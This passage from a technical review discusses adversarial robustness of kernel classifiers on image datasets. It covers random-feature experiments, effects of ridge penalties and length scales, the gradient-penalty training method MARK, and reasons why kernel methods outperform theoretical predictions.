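Yadav and colleagues varied the number of random features from 10,000 to 60,000. With Gaussian features, robust accuracy rose steadily on all three greyscale datasets, under both kinds of attack and with both squared and cross-entropy loss. At 50,000 features, a classifier trained with cross-entropy kept 43% accuracy on FashionMNIST under perturbations of 8/255, more than LeNet but less than the exact kernel methods in the table. With Laplacian features and squared loss, ordinary accuracy rose with the number of features, while robust accuracy fluctuated erratically. Classifiers trained with Laplacian features and cross-entropy became more robust with more features, although masking inflated their scores under the gradient attack.

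They argue that these results cast doubt on whether Hassani and Javanmard's finding that overparameterization hurts holds in practice, and suspect that its assumption of isotropic features is too pessimistic. But the experiment doesn't test that finding, which concerns adversarial training without a ridge penalty, because these classifiers were trained on clean images with a penalty. The experiment also barely reaches overparameterization, since each dataset has 60,000 training images and m/n ran from about 1/6 to 1.

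### Penalties, length scales and adversarial training

In Laplacian kernel ridge regression, small and moderate ridge penalties made little difference. Strong penalties reduced ordinary accuracy but improved accuracy under large attacks on the three greyscale datasets; they had no consistent benefit on SVHN. The solvable random features model also needs a much stronger penalty against strong attacks.

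The length scale mattered more. Laplacian kernels with a shorter length scale were usually more robust, though their ordinary accuracy was sometimes lower. For Gaussian kernels, the pattern varied between datasets. Rougher kernels were also more robust on three of the four datasets. The norm-based guarantee in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* suggests the opposite, since it is much weaker for rough kernels. However, that guarantee has to hold for attacks near a training input, where a rough kernel has its kink, and a new image is usually far from every training input.

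For adversarial training, Yadav and colleagues replace the attack with a gradient penalty. To first order, changing every pixel by up to ε raises the loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient. The logistic loss never changes faster than the score itself, so for two classes they minimize

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where ℓ is the logistic loss and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute entries. The problem is convex. Because it involves gradients at the training inputs, the solution contains derivatives of the kernel as well as the kernel itself:

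f(x) = Σᵢ [αᵢK(xᵢ, x) + ⟨βᵢ, ∇K(xᵢ, x)⟩],

where the gradient is taken in xᵢ. Each training image now needs d + 1 coefficients instead of one. For ten classes, the classes share one direction βᵢ per image, which saves memory but makes the problem non-convex. Yadav and colleagues call the resulting algorithm MARK.

On KMNIST, a Gaussian model trained this way at 16/255 had 88% accuracy without an attack and 82% under a 20/255 attack. Ordinary Gaussian logistic regression still had 73% at 40/255, so it should have at least that at 20/255, which limits the gain there to about 9 points. Training the first model took about a day, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet.

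This penalty acts only at the training images, and Zhang and Li found that a weak ridge penalty creates harmful flat spots in that situation. MARK's ridge penalty is millions of times smaller than ε² once the two objectives are on the same scale. MARK works anyway, perhaps because training stops after ten passes through the data and because a classifier needs flat regions around images.

### Why the theorems and the measurements differ

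None of these measurements contradicts a theorem, because no theorem covers these experiments. Several differences between the experiments and the settings the theorems cover could explain why kernel classifiers do better than one might expect from the theory.

**Classification.** A regression model suffers from any large change in its output, but a classifier fails only if the change is large enough to alter its decision. With two classes and a Euclidean attack, this takes a perturbation of length about

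|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

Dividing f by ten also divides its gradient by ten but leaves this distance unchanged, so a lower bound on the gradient alone gives no information about a classifier's robustness. The image-by-image comparison measures the distance but not the score and gradient separately, so it can't show whether kernel classifiers do well because their scores are far apart or because their gradients are small.

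**Label noise.** Bombari and colleagues' lower bound is proportional to τ, and Hou and colleagues' result for interpolation depends on an attacker reaching a badly mislabelled training point, but the image datasets contain few wrong labels. Yadav and colleagues suggest that near-interpolation may be compatible with robustness. Results for the nearest-neighbour rule, which fits every training label by giving each image the label of the closest training image, support this. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) proves that, under assumptions about the data, the rule's accuracy under small attacks approaches 100% as the training set grows. The rule also outperformed adversarial training on 135 image problems when robustness was measured against both Euclidean and per-pixel attacks. Flipping some training labels and measuring robust accuracy again would test the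 effect of label noise directly, but the 2026 study doesn't do this.

**Tuning.** The study tests this explanation most directly. The ridge penalty can't account for much, since robustness hardly changed over most of the penalty's range. The length scale can account for a lot, at least for the Laplacian kernel. The high-dimensional theorems mostly concern kernels as wide as the typical distance between inputs, which act almost like low-degree polynomials. A narrower kernel acts more like the nearest-neighbour rule.

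In theory, width is harmful when a model is trained on attacked data, but most of the classifiers in the study were trained without adversarial training. MARK comes closest to testing this, because its Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many random features. Its model stayed accurate, but it also uses a norm penalty and early stopping, either of which could prevent the harm. Wang and colleagues' attack on lazily trained networks does not apply to kernel ridge regression, which has no random starting function for an attacker to exploit.

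Isotropic data are a poor model for FashionMNIST images. Changing each of an image's 784 pixels by up to 8/255 moves the image by at most 0.88, about 7% of its typical length. For Gaussian inputs of length √d = 28, the same fraction is a radius of about 2, and an attack of that size could flip the sign of the true function ⟨β, x⟩, with ‖β‖ = 1, at 95% of inputs. Yet Laplacian ridge regression still classifies 66% of the FashionMNIST images correctly under the 8/255 attack.

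Tsilivis and Kempe's work suggests why. They split the NTK's prediction into one part per eigenvector of the kernel matrix and tested each part as a classifier. The robust parts mostly belonged to the largest eigenvalues, which training fits first. Isotropic data have no such small set of dominant directions. But a classifier built only from the robust parts was not robust enough, so the dominant directions are not the whole explanation. The 2026 study offers isotropy only as a plausible reason and doesn't test it by varying the data's geometry.

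Clean labels and favourable geometry also can't explain why kernel classifiers beat networks trained on the same images. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the loss may be flatter for an attacker when the classifier is a kernel method. They leave for future work a proof that kernel classifiers' decision boundaries lie farther from the data.
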